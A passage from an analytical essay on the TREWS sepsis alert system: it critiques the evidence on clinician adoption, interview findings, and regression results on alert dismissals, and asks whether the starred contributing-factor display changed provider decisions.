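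Adoption in this sense measures participation. A hospital would have an adoption rate of 100% whether its providers confirmed every alert or dismissed every one within a minute. Henry and colleagues chose the measure because TREWS was meant to get a provider to evaluate the patient, and it makes sense for that purpose. They also call it a "strong proxy" for evaluations that took place, because so many alerts had an entry. This reasonably addresses the concern that some doctors acted without opening the page. It is weaker evidence that each entry followed a careful look at the patient, and the preprint suggests that busy staff may have seen dismissal as the faster way to deal with an alert.

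A high response rate also does not show that providers relied on TREWS to the right degree. Providers rely on an alert appropriately when they let it change their minds if it is right and override it if it is wrong. To measure that, researchers would need to know what each provider thought before seeing the alert. A hospital where doctors had already reached their own conclusions and merely recorded them on the page could produce the same table of confirmations and dismissals as one where half the doctors changed their minds because of the alert.

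The cells of the table are just as ambiguous. The 5,256 confirmations for patients without the label could include false alarms that doctors trusted too readily, as well as cases of real sepsis that the label missed. The 2,215 dismissals for patients with the label could include good warnings that doctors wrongly overruled, as well as cases where doctors knew something that wasn't in the record. Henry and colleagues say they had no way to measure whether the alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics. Such a measure would have helped to distinguish the harmful confirmations from the harmless ones.

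In many cases the provider may have suspected an infection before the TREWS alert appeared. Henry and colleagues limited their analysis of treatment times to patients whose care the alert could still have affected, which left 3,775 of the 8,033 patients with both an alert and the sepsis label. They excluded patients who already had an antibiotic order, who received no antibiotics in the 24 hours after the alert, or whose alert came before they had a bed in the emergency department. The preprint does not give the number excluded for each reason. If a doctor ordered antibiotics before the alert appeared, the starred factors cannot have first raised the suspicion of infection, even if the same doctor later opened the page and confirmed the alert.

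## What physicians and nurses said in interviews

Because the logs don't record why providers answered TREWS alerts as they did, Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians at the 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. The clinicians generally did not consider understanding the model's calculation a main reason to use TREWS, and they had little time to look into which factors mattered most. They relied more on examining the patient, their experience with earlier alerts and people they trusted.

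### Twenty interviews at one hospital

All of the participants had used TREWS for at least six months.

| Unit | Physicians | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 4 | 3 |
| Critical care | 4 | 4 |
| General wards | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 7 |

When the interviews began, the emergency department had been using the alert for 11 months and the other units for six. Any ward physician interviewed early on must therefore have used it almost from its launch.

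Two graduate research assistants interviewed clinicians at the hospital, in places such as nurses' stations and private offices. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer had prepared questions but could follow up on the answers. Among other things, the interviewers asked clinicians how they would describe TREWS to a coworker who had never used it, and what information they considered when evaluating an alert, whether on the alert page or elsewhere. The question about information is the closest of the published questions to the factor display, but the paper's main text does not report how many people mentioned the factors or the stars in reply.

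The researchers analyzed the transcripts using grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what people say instead of testing one chosen beforehand. Three researchers read all the transcripts and labeled passages with broad preliminary themes. They agreed on a shared list of labels, tried it on the same transcripts and revised it where they disagreed. Next, they grouped related labels. For example, "Trust in AI" included separate labels for trust based on experience and trust based on colleagues' recommendations. Finally, they narrowed the list to the labels most central to how people used machine learning. Once further rounds produced no more disagreements, they divided up the remaining transcripts.

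This method is good at finding concerns that nobody thought to ask about, but it can't measure how common they are. Henry and colleagues mostly write that "many" or "several" clinicians held a view, without giving a number. The method also favors topics that people talk about a lot. If clinicians rarely looked at the stars, they would have had little to say about them, and the researchers could have set aside those few remarks as too tangential. The stars may therefore have been useful to the people who read them, even though they have only a small place in the published themes.

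The researchers kept interviewing until they heard no new themes. This stopping rule is reasonable for finding common opinions, but it can miss rarer ones. If one clinician in ten relied heavily on the stars, a random group of 20 would include none of them about 12% of the time, and a random group of seven nurses would include none about 48% of the time.

### How clinicians thought TREWS worked

Most of the clinicians thought TREWS was more "sophisticated" than an ordinary alert but could not explain how its logic differed. They often attributed its better performance to the larger number of measurements it considered. That is only part of the explanation, because TREWS also combines the measurements into a single risk score, while a fixed rule could check a hundred measurements without doing so.

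Others believed that TREWS simply checked whether measurements had crossed set limits, as the old pop-up did. They were wrong about how the model calculated risk, but the mistake was understandable. The version at this hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, and doctors usually define such signs by cut-offs, so alerts must often have seemed to appear because a value had crossed a limit. The alert page may also have encouraged the idea, because its list of measurements, some with stars beside them, looks rather like a list of failed tests.

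Someone with this belief could easily misread the stars. Suppose the page stars a heart rate of 95, which is within the usual adult range, but not a clearly abnormal creatinine. A clinician who thinks in terms of limits might conclude that the star is a mistake and that the creatinine is acceptable because it has no star. Both conclusions would be unfounded, because TREWS stars values according to how much they affect the estimated risk. Henry and colleagues do not report whether anyone made this kind of error.

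The researchers report that the clinicians' limited understanding of the system was not much of a barrier to using it. This surprised them, because earlier research had suggested that doctors might not accept recommendations from a model they did not understand. *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI* (Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 studies of tools in routine use and found concerns about poor understanding in ten of them. The TREWS interviews were among the ten, but the reviewers singled them out because the clinicians did not consider the problem a major obstacle.

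Two outside experts quoted in Popular Science's *Sepsis sneaks up on thousands Americans every year* disagree about whether clinicians should be content with so little understanding. James Adams, who chairs emergency medicine at Northwestern University, points out that doctors don't always know how their drugs work either. Fei Wang, a health informatics researcher at Cornell University, considers this thinking dangerous, because it is hard to be confident that an algorithm is accurate if nobody can see how it reaches its results. Adams's comparison is fair for a drug that has done well in controlled trials, but the clinicians in these interviews were using TREWS before its developers had published any study of its effect on patients, and nobody had tested it in a randomized trial.

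### The calculation, the findings and the patient

A clinician who asks why an alert appeared may want to know how the model calculates risk, which findings led to that alert, or whether the alert fits the patient. These questions are easy to confuse, and the interviews provide much more information about some than others.

A hypothetical patient has just had a seizure and has a high lactate, which is the main reason for a sepsis alert. A doctor would know that a seizure can raise lactate without any infection, and could use that to judge whether the alert fits. The doctor doesn't need to know how the model weighs lactate against everything else in the record, but it helps to know that lactate was the main reason for the alert. A starred factor could therefore save time, even for someone with no interest in machine learning.

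Henry and colleagues define interpretability as understanding the model's calculations for a specific patient. They found that clinicians did not see this as a primary reason to use TREWS. One physician thought it would be "more than enough" to know that TREWS was a machine-learning tool that did data mining.

The clinicians also did not expect understanding the system's logic in an individual case to change their decisions. This finding bears more directly on the factor display, since the stars partly explain that logic. But it is unclear whether the clinicians had the stars in mind or something more technical. A doctor could sincerely believe that the logic made no difference and still glance at the list to see what had set off the alert.

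The paper contains very little on the findings themselves. Henry and colleagues write that competing demands on clinicians' time limited their ability to explore advanced features such as the feature-importance measures, which were the stars on this page. They call for more work on how to communicate feature importance efficiently, so they evidently had not concluded that clinicians would never want the information. Noticing a star takes only a second, though, so clinicians who had no time to "explore" the feature may still have looked at it.

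Popular Science quotes a provider who said that seeing "all of the factors that are playing a role in the decision" helped them trust TREWS. The provider did not think they needed to understand more than that, so they wanted the findings but not the calculation. The word "all" suggests that the full list mattered to them at least as much as the stars. The article does not give a source for the quote, which isn't in the main text of the interview paper but may come from the same interviews.

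The article then goes too far by claiming that providers trusted TREWS largely because they could see the measurements behind an alert. Kathleen Blake, a senior adviser at the AMA, similarly says the researchers suggest that clinicians adopted TREWS because it told them which factors had triggered an alert. Albert Wu, who co-wrote the interview paper, also praised the system's transparency to Popular Science. Yet in that paper, Wu and his coauthors conclude that many of the most influential sources of trust lay outside the moment when a clinician evaluates an alert, which is hard to reconcile with the list on the alert page being the main source.

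Blake's explanation fits the interviews better if it is applied to the meetings before launch. The team's explanations there could have built trust even among people who never read the factors for a particular patient.

### What clinicians relied on instead

Physicians placed great weight on seeing the patient themselves. At the bedside they could notice visible cues and ask questions, which several providers said the model could not replicate. One emergency physician said TREWS "can't help you with what it can't see." The factor list could in principle have helped with this check by showing which information the model already had, so that the doctor could concentrate on what was missing, but the paper contains no example of anyone using it that way.

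Henry and colleagues think that waiting for organ dysfunction probably made the alerts easier to accept. They also asked what would persuade clinicians to act on an alert before the patient had apparent symptoms. Suggestions included evidence from clinical trials and personally seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. They report no suggestion of a better explanation of the alert, which is striking because a doctor would have to rely mostly on the list of factors when a patient has no symptoms.

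Clinicians also learned by watching how TREWS responded to different kinds of patients. Someone who has seen it flag three patients correctly and two who were obviously dehydrated will start to form a view of when to take it seriously. But one clinician's own experience could be limited. In the logs from all five hospitals, providers averaged about 14 evaluations each, and at the published precision only three or four of those alerts would have been for patients with the sepsis label. Clinicians could also learn from watching alerts that their colleagues answered.

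Clinicians also got uneven feedback on their decisions. An emergency physician who dismissed an alert might never hear that the patient developed sepsis on the ward two days later. A physician who confirmed an alert and gave antibiotics might see the patient recover and credit the alert, even if the patient never had sepsis. Such experience can make clinicians more confident in their judgments about alerts without making those judgments more accurate.

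The stars may have played some part in this learning. A new user might read them closely for the first few weeks, learn which patterns lead to an alert, and then stop looking. Interviews with people who had used the system for at least six months would tend to take place after that point. Henry and colleagues do not separate early use from later use, so we can't tell whether this happened.

Many clinicians also used TREWS because a colleague or department head had endorsed it, or because they had seen descriptions of how the team developed and tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build the model and which they had used to test it, and whether the test group "looks like the patients that I'm treating". The stars in the contributing-factor display could not show this. A model can give a clear reason for an alert and still perform badly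 on a population that was not represented in its training data.

Clinicians had limited published evidence to consult at the time. The studies of TREWS across the five hospitals did not appear until 2021 and 2022, so the interviewees must have learned much of what they knew about its performance from the 2015 study of the earlier model or from the team introducing the system. Endorsements by colleagues may have originated with the same team, so several apparent reasons for trust could have had a single source.

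Clinicians also valued direct access to that team. They could ask about design choices during training sessions and have a say in the interface and the sensitivity of the alerts. One wanted to know the motivation behind the tool because using it meant "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool". Unlike a starred list, this kind of explanation covers the people who made the system and the choices they made, and a clinician can get it once, away from the patient, instead of looking for it at every alert.

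*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary on medical AI, also attributes much of TREWS's success to clinicians' involvement in its design. It calls this involvement the clearest methodological difference between TREWS and the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert that performed much worse in practice. It acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their training data, definition of sepsis and support from hospitals. The interviews make the commentary's explanation plausible, because clinicians described their input as an improvement on earlier deployments. But the interviews can't show how much difference that input made, since nobody introduced TREWS at a similar hospital without it.

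### What physicians and nurses used the alerts for

Physicians said the alert might prompt them to consider another diagnosis, but they distinguished this from the system "swaying" them, and they followed their own judgment when they disagreed with it. The distinction is mainly about who makes the decision. If a physician reconsiders a case because of an alert and then orders blood cultures, the order still resulted from TREWS, even if the physician alone decided to place it.

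The factors seem most helpful for reconsidering a diagnosis. For example, a doctor might admit a breathless patient with a diagnosis of heart failure. An icon alone would suggest sepsis without showing what the doctor might have overlooked, whereas a starred white blood cell count could draw attention to a possible pneumonia. The interviews support the idea that the alert makes physicians think again, but the paper does not describe a case in which a particular factor did so.

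Physicians and nurses called TREWS a "second pair of eyes" that could draw their attention to a patient or a change in a patient's condition. They felt overwhelmed with clinical information, and one physician welcomed anything that helped with "cognitive unloading". Suchi Saria, the founder of Bayesian Health, told Popular Science that a provider would need about 20 to 40 minutes to go through the same data by hand. The alert saves some of that effort by showing which patient's record to open. Clinicians who read the list of contributing factors could save more, because it points to the relevant results.

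In the emergency department, TREWS helped physicians and nurses decide which patients to see next. A nurse there said the staff tried to get flagged patients "in front of a provider a little bit quicker" or to start some of the work in triage, where nurses assess how urgent each new case is. This could help when the waiting room is full, because a nurse can move a patient up the line without deciding whether the patient has sepsis.

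In Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, Karin Molander, an emergency physician who took no part in developing TREWS, describes a small reminder that the patient is at risk, together with the reasons for concern. The article suggests that this helps busy staff decide whom to check first. But on the Johns Hopkins system, the reasons were on the alert page and the patient list showed only the icon, so a nurse choosing between five waiting patients could put the flagged one first without seeing the reasons.

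Clinicians also found that TREWS prompted them to take urgent steps on time and helped them coordinate with their team. The treatment section of the page seems better suited to these uses than the contributing factors. The published interviews include no example of a nurse citing a starred lactate to persuade a doctor to come quickly, though this could have happened.

### Worries about over-reliance and imposed care

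Several clinicians, though generally enthusiastic, worried that people would come to depend on automated systems and lose some of their own skill. One expected many colleagues to "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do" and stop assessing patients, and had already seen this happen. The physicians generally described themselves as keeping control of their own decisions, so either the over-reliant ones were not in the sample or the habit is easier to notice in other people.

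Several clinicians also worried that regulators might use systems like TREWS to standardize care, even where the clinician at the bedside disagreed. They thought this could lead to overtreatment and harm patients, especially if alerts came before a clinician had recognized any illness. The worry was understandable because US hospitals are already scored on timed sepsis care. If a regulator started a three-hour clock at the alert, a physician who thought the patient was merely dehydrated would have to choose between giving an unnecessary antibiotic and missing the target.

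Saria says TREWS leaves this choice to the clinician, and told Scientific American that providers "can choose to disagree". The alert page did let them disagree, and providers dismissed most of the alerts they answered. But the clinicians were worried about what an outside agency might later do with such a system, which the page's design can't prevent.

### One hospital and 20 willing users

Henry and colleagues name the small sample and the single hospital as the study's main limitation, but note that they interviewed people from several types of unit and that later data from five hospitals showed the same high adoption. The later data are only partly convincing, because providers elsewhere could have answered their alerts for different reasons. Two of the five were academic hospitals, where doctors in training might have read the factors more closely than experienced physicians at a community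 hospital did.

The interviewees were also willing users who had worked with TREWS for at least six months and agreed to be interviewed. Clinicians who ignored the icon from the first week were unlikely to be among them. The researchers acknowledge that new technology may not usually be received so warmly, and they describe their conclusions as provisional.

This selection of interviewees could bias the findings about the factor display in either direction. Keen users may have explored the page more than their colleagues did, and if even they had little interest in the stars, the average clinician probably had less. But people who already trust a system have little need for an explanation. Skeptical doctors, who might have wanted to see the evidence for every alert, are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

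No ward nurses took part in the interviews. Henry and colleagues describe their sample as representative of nurses and physicians across unit types and do not discuss this gap. Ward nurses' absence matters because they do not watch their patients as continuously as intensive care nurses do, so they are more likely to learn something new from an alert. They could also screen and escalate alerts, which would have given them a reason to read the contributing factors before calling a provider.

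The interviewers were familiar with TREWS, and all the authors, including the system's developers, helped to write the questions. An informed interviewer can follow up on a technical remark, but a clinician may be reluctant to tell someone connected with the project that part of the page is useless. The researchers discussed their disagreements over coding until they reached a consensus, partly to reduce their own biases. This makes the labeling more reliable but can't correct for anything interviewees were too polite to mention. They did criticize AI in medicine fairly freely, so politeness can't have been overwhelming.

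More seriously, the study relied on clinicians' own accounts of their behavior. Nobody watched them use the page or recorded where they looked. A doctor might be influenced by a starred lactate without remembering it, or praise the list of factors but hardly ever read it. People are often unsure what has influenced them, and these physicians had a professional reason to emphasize their independence. Henry and colleagues recommend testing their conclusions in further studies designed for the purpose.

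Ayorinde and colleagues judged that the interview study met all the relevant criteria on a standard checklist for research quality, as did 11 of the other qualitative studies in their review. The checklist covers whether the methods suit the question and the data support the interpretation, so a study can meet it without showing how many people used a particular feature. Even a published count would have been imprecise. If 5 of 20 randomly chosen clinicians had said that they regularly read the stars, the true share among all users could plausibly have been anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Outsiders can't make such a count because the researchers keep the transcripts private to protect the participants and offer only summaries on request.

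## Why responses differed between departments, shifts and users

Emergency department providers were more likely than inpatient providers to answer a TREWS alert within three hours, and about half as likely to dismiss one when the patient had sepsis. Providers who had recently used the alert page differed from other providers in the same two ways. Henry and colleagues attribute these patterns largely to trust and familiarity, but their data are also consistent with some more mundane explanations.

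### The two regressions

The preprint contains two analyses of patients with the retrospective sepsis label. In the first, the outcome was whether a provider answered the alert within three hours, which happened for 3,035 (80%) of the 3,775 patients whose treatment the alert could still have affected. In the second, the outcome was whether a timely answer was a dismissal, which happened for 712 (29%) of the stricter group of 2,463 patients with a long course of antibiotics.

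Both analyses use logistic regression and adjust each factor for the others. Emergency, intensive care and general ward providers who used TREWS helped choose the 13 factors. The results are risk ratios, so 1.22 means 22% more likely and 0.47 means less than half as likely. The range in parentheses is the 95% confidence interval. If it includes 1, the data don't clearly show a difference.

| Factor | Timely evaluation | Dismissal |
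|---|---|---|
| Emergency department provider | 1.22 (1.14–1.32) | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) |
| Provider answered another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 (1.19–1.26) | 0.66 (0.56–0.73) |
| Many recent alerts in the unit | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |
| Many recent admissions to the unit | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | 0.98 (0.86–1.12) |
| Alert from 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.12 (0.99–1.28) |
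| Alert from 3 p.m. to 11 p.m. | 0.98 (0.95–1.00) | 1.20 (1.09–1.33) |
| Alert from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 1.01 (0.97–1.04) | 1.19 (1.07–1.36) |
| High acute severity | 0.97 (0.94–1.01) | 1.46 (1.28–1.66) |
| Key sepsis symptoms absent | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | 1.28 (1.06–1.45) |
| Age over 70 | 1.06 (1.03–1.10) | 0.69 (0.60–0.75) |
| Heart attack, stroke or acute respiratory failure | 1.00 (0.97–1.03) | 1.11 (0.97–1.32) |
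| Chronic lung, kidney or heart disease | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) | 1.08 (0.97–1.22) |
| Many chronic illnesses | 1.02 (0.97–1.08) | 0.90 (0.75–1.05) |

The preprint gives no separate dismissal rates for the two settings, so the inpatient rate in this example is assumed. If inpatient providers dismissed 50 of every 100 alerts on these patients, a ratio of 0.47 would mean that emergency providers dismissed about 24 of every 100 comparable alerts. Those rates would fit the overall figure of 29% if roughly four in five of the alerts came from the emergency department.

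Working in the emergency department made about as much difference to whether providers answered in time as to whether they dismissed the alert. The ratio for timely answers, 1.22, looks much weaker partly because most providers answered in time anyway. If inpatient providers answered 68 of 100 alerts within three hours, emergency providers would have answered 83, and the number without a timely answer would fall from 32 to 17, or by nearly half.

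The smaller effects are less certain. With 26 ratios in the table, about one would appear to show a difference by chance even if none of the factors mattered. The preprint also doesn't mention adjusting for the many alerts that went to the same people. Without that adjustment, if a few emergency doctors each answered hundreds of alerts, their responses would be treated as independent, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the intervals suggest. The emergency department's ratio of 0.47 would probably still show a difference after the adjustment, but the 1.03 for daytime alerts might not.

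Both analyses include only patients who received antibiotics within a day of the alert. The ratios therefore leave out dismissals after which the patient went untreated during that time, and these may have been the most harmful.

### Three kinds of trust in the emergency department

Henry and colleagues interpret the differences using Hoff and Bashir's model of trust in automation, which distinguishes dispositional, situational and learned trust. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes dispositional trust as a person's stable tendency to trust automation in general, which can vary with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including how confident the user feels at the time. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* divides learned trust into the trust people have before they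 use a system and the trust they develop while using it.

Dispositional trust could explain the emergency department's results only if its doctors were keener on new tools than other doctors. Henry and colleagues suggest that some providers are more willing to adopt such tools, but they had no data on providers' attitudes or backgrounds. Nothing in the preprint indicates that these providers were concentrated in emergency medicine.

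Learned trust is more plausible, since most first alerts occurred in the emergency department and its providers got more practice. At the interview hospital, they also started using the alert about four months before the inpatient units. The regressions partly account for this practice because they adjust for recent use of the alert. Adjustment lowered the emergency department's ratio for timely answers from 1.35 to 1.22, so recent use and the other recorded factors together explain roughly a third of the difference. For dismissals, adjustment only moved the ratio from 0.39 to 0.47.

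The adjustment treats a provider who answered one alert in the past month the same as a provider who answered 40. Emergency providers were probably more often near the upper end of that range, so the adjustment could understate how much of the gap learned trust explains.

Henry and colleagues also give several situational reasons. Emergency doctors see patients early, when they know little about them, so a hint from TREWS may be more valuable. Emergency departments also emphasize standard procedures for sepsis, largely because of SEP-1, and an alert fits easily into these procedures. Finally, emergency doctors' work keeps them in the electronic record, where the icon appears.

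How long clinicians spend in the record has little to do with whether they trust TREWS. A surgeon who spends three hours in the operating room could trust it completely and still answer an alert late. Time in the record can explain differences in the timely-answer ratio but not in the dismissal ratio, because the dismissal analysis includes only alerts that someone answered within three hours.

Uncertainty and standard procedures better explain the dismissals. In a hypothetical case, a ward doctor has treated a patient for four days and knows that her blood pressure always drops after a certain drug. An emergency doctor seeing a similar patient for the first time doesn't have this knowledge. The ward doctor has more reasons to dismiss the alert, and sometimes those reasons will be wrong.

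The lower dismissal rate also doesn't prove that emergency providers were better at recognizing sepsis, because the regression covers only patients with the sepsis label. A doctor who confirmed every alert without reading it would have a dismissal rate of zero. Pressure to meet SEP-1 targets could lead a department to confirm doubtful cases. Ruling this out would require the matching ratio for patients without sepsis, which Henry and colleagues don't report.

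The patients may have differed too. Many ward patients already have an antibiotic order when an alert appears, and the analyses exclude them, so the remaining inpatients could be an unusual group. The factors adjusted for include age, severity and chronic illness, but not the reason for admission or the hospital. If the hospital with the most enthusiastic staff also had a larger share of its alerts in the emergency department than other hospitals did, the staff's enthusiasm would look like an effect of the department.

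Henry and colleagues combined all inpatient providers into one group because there were too few inpatient alerts to analyze medical and surgical providers separately. In the earlier example, where inpatient providers answered 68 of 100 alerts in time, intensive care might have answered 80 of every 100 and the surgical wards 56. The published ratio would be the same if those figures were reversed, because it compares the emergency department with all inpatient providers combined. It therefore can't show which wards were slow to answer alerts or quick to dismiss them.

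### Recent users and habitual responders

Recent users, defined as providers who had answered any TREWS alert in the past 30 days, had a higher rate of timely answers. They may have learned to trust the alerts, as clinicians in the interviews described learning from experience, but some may simply be in the habit of answering alerts.

An invented example shows how large an effect habit alone could have. Suppose half the doctors in a hospital answer 90% of their alerts in time, the other half answer 60%, and experience never changes either rate. Each doctor receives two alerts in a month. Doctors who answer their first alert are more likely to be from the 90% group, so together they answer 78% of their second alerts, compared with 66% for doctors who missed their first. The ratio is 1.18, close to the published 1.22.

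Comparing each provider's early alerts with the same provider's later ones would help to separate learning from habit. The preprint reports no such comparison.

Habit is a weaker explanation for the lower dismissal rate, since a provider could answer every alert and still dismiss them all. Recent users may have seen TREWS identify sepsis correctly and become more willing to believe it. They may also have treated more patients with sepsis and become better at recognizing it without help from TREWS. Or they may have read enough lists of contributing factors to understand new ones faster. The logs don't show which of these explanations is right.

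The definition of a recent user also does not account for how the earlier alerts turned out. About a quarter of the visits that TREWS flagged had the sepsis label, so a provider would get four false alarms in a row about 32% of the time, which could easily reduce trust. A provider who lost trust in TREWS and stopped responding would no longer count as a recent user after 30 days. The remaining recent users would be those who still found the alert worthwhile, which could partly explain their low dismissal rate.

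Henry and colleagues suggest letting providers practice with TREWS in a simulated setting. This should help if unfamiliarity is the problem, but it would probably do less for providers who know the system well and have decided to ignore it.

### Alert load and time of day

Providers were slightly less likely to answer in time when their unit had received many alerts. A unit's load counted as high if it had more than two alerts in the past 24 hours and more than its own median. The ratio was 0.94, so providers who answered 82 of 100 alerts in time on a quiet day would answer about 77 on a busy one. Measuring load over six hours instead of 24 did not change the statistical significance.

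This is consistent with alert fatigue, but only a mild form. The measure counts alerts per unit rather than per provider, so someone who had just started a shift might have seen none of them. A high alert load had no clear relationship with dismissals. If frequent alerts had made providers doubt TREWS, they would probably have dismissed more of them. It seems more likely that they were short of time or attention and left the silent icon for later.

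TREWS also flagged only about 13 visits a day at each hospital, spread over several units. The small effect of a high load is therefore weak evidence of how providers would respond to a system that produced far more alerts.

Time of day had little effect on whether providers responded to alerts on time, but Henry and colleagues report more dismissals in the evening and overnight. They suggest that emergency departments get more crowded as the day goes on, and that busy providers may see dismissing an alert as faster than completing the documentation. Dismissing an alert also required some documentation, since the provider had to review the signs of organ dysfunction, but confirming sepsis could mean more work outside the TREWS page, such as getting cultures drawn and antibiotics started.

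Elsewhere, the preprint uses workload to explain the opposite behavior. It cites earlier research in which busy people relied more on automated tools, and argues that a heavy workload could be one reason adoption was higher in the emergency department. Both effects could be real, because a busy doctor might rely on an alert to choose the next patient and then rush through the form. But workload can't convincingly explain both without direct evidence.

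The closest thing to direct evidence about workload is the number of recent admissions, which had no clear relationship with timely answers or dismissals after adjustment. It is a rather poor measure, though, because it counts patients admitted to a unit in the past three hours but not those still waiting from earlier or the number of staff on duty. An emergency department could have few new arrivals at 2 a.m. but a full waiting room and only two doctors.

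The adjusted dismissal ratios are above 1 for all three shifts, which together cover the whole day, but dismissals can't be more likely than usual at every hour. The unadjusted ratios (0.87 for the day shift, 1.04 for the evening and 1.15 for the night) make sense as comparisons of each shift with the other two, but the reference group for the adjusted ratios is unclear.

One possible cause is how the model handled the shifts. The preprint describes an adjusted model containing every listed factor, which would include all three shifts. Researchers often calculate an adjusted ratio by running the model for every patient with a factor switched on, then again with it switched off. For an alert at 10 a.m., switching off the day shift without switching on another would leave the alert in no shift at all. All three shifts could then have higher dismissal rates than this impossible alternative.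 The preprint doesn't give enough detail to confirm that this happened.

If all three ratios share a reference group, dividing one by another gives a rough comparison between shifts. The evening ratio of 1.20 divided by the daytime ratio of 1.12 is about 1.07, so dismissals would be about 7% more likely in the evening than in the daytime, not 20%. This small difference, along with the heavy overlap between the two shifts' intervals, is weak support for any theory about tired or overworked evening staff.

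### Dismissal when sepsis looks atypical

A patient's condition had almost no effect on whether a provider answered the alert in time, though providers were slightly more likely to do so for patients over 70. Henry and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that providers were willing to engage with alerts even when sepsis wasn't obvious. The patient's condition did, however, considerably affect which answer providers gave.

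Providers were 28% more likely to dismiss an alert if key sepsis symptoms were absent. Henry and colleagues counted these symptoms as absent if the patient had no more than one of the following before the alert: a lactate above 2, an abnormally high or low white blood cell count, and an abnormally high or low temperature. A patient with a lactate of 6 but a normal temperature and white cell count would therefore be in the "absent" group, even though that lactate would worry most doctors. A patient whose lactate nobody had measured could also be in that group.

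This result appears only after adjustment for other recorded differences between patients. The unadjusted ratio was 1.01, so providers dismissed alerts at practically the same rate whether or not the key symptoms were present. One likely reason is that the measure of acute severity, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II), includes temperature and white cell count. Patients without the key symptoms therefore tend to score lower, and providers dismissed fewer alerts on patients with low scores. This could have cancelled out the effect of missing symptoms in the unadjusted figures.

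The 1.28 thus comes from comparing patients who are about equally ill by that score, some with the usual signs of infection and others ill in less typical ways. That is the right comparison for studying atypical sepsis, but it depends on the model correctly separating several closely related measurements.

Severity had a stronger effect. Providers were 46% more likely to dismiss an alert for sicker patients, those with a SAPS II score above the median. Very ill patients often have another condition that could explain the abnormal results. Henry and colleagues argue that providers tend to confirm an alert when the evidence for sepsis is clear and there is no competing explanation.

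Their more direct measure of competing explanations, a diagnosis of heart attack, stroke or acute respiratory failure, gives only modest support. Before adjustment, providers were 27% more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with one of these diagnoses. After adjustment, the figure was 11%, with an interval that included no difference. The diagnoses come from codes for the whole hospital stay, so some may date from after the alert. Sepsis can also cause respiratory failure, so the "alternative" diagnosis may sometimes have been a result of the sepsis that the provider dismissed.

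Chronic lung, kidney and heart disease mattered less than the researchers had expected. They thought providers might dismiss alerts on these patients because the large volumes of fluid in standard sepsis treatment can be dangerous for them. But the ratio was only 1.08, and its interval also included 1.

By contrast, providers were less likely to dismiss alerts on patients over 70. If they dismissed 34 of 100 alerts on patients aged 70 or under, the ratio of 0.69 implies they would dismiss about 23 of 100 comparable alerts on patients over 70. Sepsis is often harder to recognize in older people, who may not develop a fever, so this result doesn't fit a simple rule that providers dismiss more alerts on atypical patients. Providers may have been reluctant to dismiss alerts on older patients because they knew how quickly these patients can get worse.

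These findings suggest that doctors may have dismissed alerts for atypical patients more often because the alert page showed fewer familiar signs of sepsis among the contributing factors. If the page stars a lactate of 4, a white cell count of 18 and a temperature of 39°C, most doctors will think of infection. For another patient with the same estimated risk, it might star a low platelet count, a raised urea level and an old diagnosis. That alert could be just as sound, but doctors would find it harder to recognize sepsis from those factors.

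The higher dismissal rate for patients without key symptoms fits this idea. The result for severely ill patients fits only if what mattered was whether the factors pointed to sepsis specifically, because these patients probably had more abnormal values for the page to list, not fewer. Low blood pressure and high lactate are alarming, but in a patient with chest pain they may suggest a heart attack.

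None of this shows whether the display influenced providers' responses, because the same information was available elsewhere. For example, a provider could learn from the rest of the chart or at the bedside that a patient had no fever. The provider would then have less reason to suspect an infection, and could dismiss the alert for that reason alone without looking at the contributing factors.

The analysis also doesn't include the stars. Henry and colleagues classified patients by their measurements, so a lactate of 2.1 would count as a key symptom even if it had no star. A more direct test would compare patients with similar measurements but different stars, which could happen when overlapping results reduced each other's importance scores. If stars on familiar measurements persuaded providers, they should have dismissed fewer alerts for patients who had those stars.

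All the alerts came with the same kind of page, so the direction of any effect the list had is unknown. The list might have discouraged providers by showing them unfamiliar reasons. Or it might have helped them notice sepsis they would otherwise have missed, in which case the difference between typical and atypical patients would have been larger without it.

Some of the dismissals may also have been correct, since the retrospective label is probably least reliable for patients who lack the usual signs. Henry and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians more about unusual presentations, which could reduce missed cases even if clinicians don't read the stars. This training could also lead clinicians to confirm more false alarms, so a hospital that tried it would need to track responses to alerts for patients without sepsis as well.

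## Whether showing the factors changed decisions

None of the published TREWS studies compared alerts that listed the contributing factors with alerts that didn't, so it is unknown whether the list changed what providers decided. The developers have given two different accounts of how much the list mattered. Research on other tools suggests that an explanation can improve clinicians' opinion of a system without making them more likely to follow its advice.

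### The developers' two accounts

In the preprint, Henry and colleagues discuss why providers answered so many alerts. They begin with TREWS's accuracy and low number of alerts, contrasting it with a widely used sepsis alert that caught only 33% of cases and had a precision of 2.4%. They then write that two other features "may have also improved" adoption. TREWS was available inside the patient record, and its page gave context for each alert "to avoid 'black box' presentation", in which users see a system's output but not how the system arrived at it.

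The preprint contains no test of this guess. Kathleen Blake's explanation for the AMA seems to be based on it, although the developers had put it last.

In the interviews, clinicians did not consider understanding the model's calculations a main reason to use TREWS. This seems to conflict with the preprint, but both accounts could be true. The "context" in the preprint was a list of measurements, which a doctor can find useful without caring how the model combined them.

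The list could also have raised the response rate without changing any diagnoses. In that case, a clinician who told the interviewers that the system's logic didn't affect decisions would have been right.

Providers saw the list of contributing factors only after clicking the icon, so it can't have led anyone to open their first alert. It could only have increased adoption by making them more likely to complete the evaluation once they were on the page, or to open later alerts.

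### Why the rollout can't settle it

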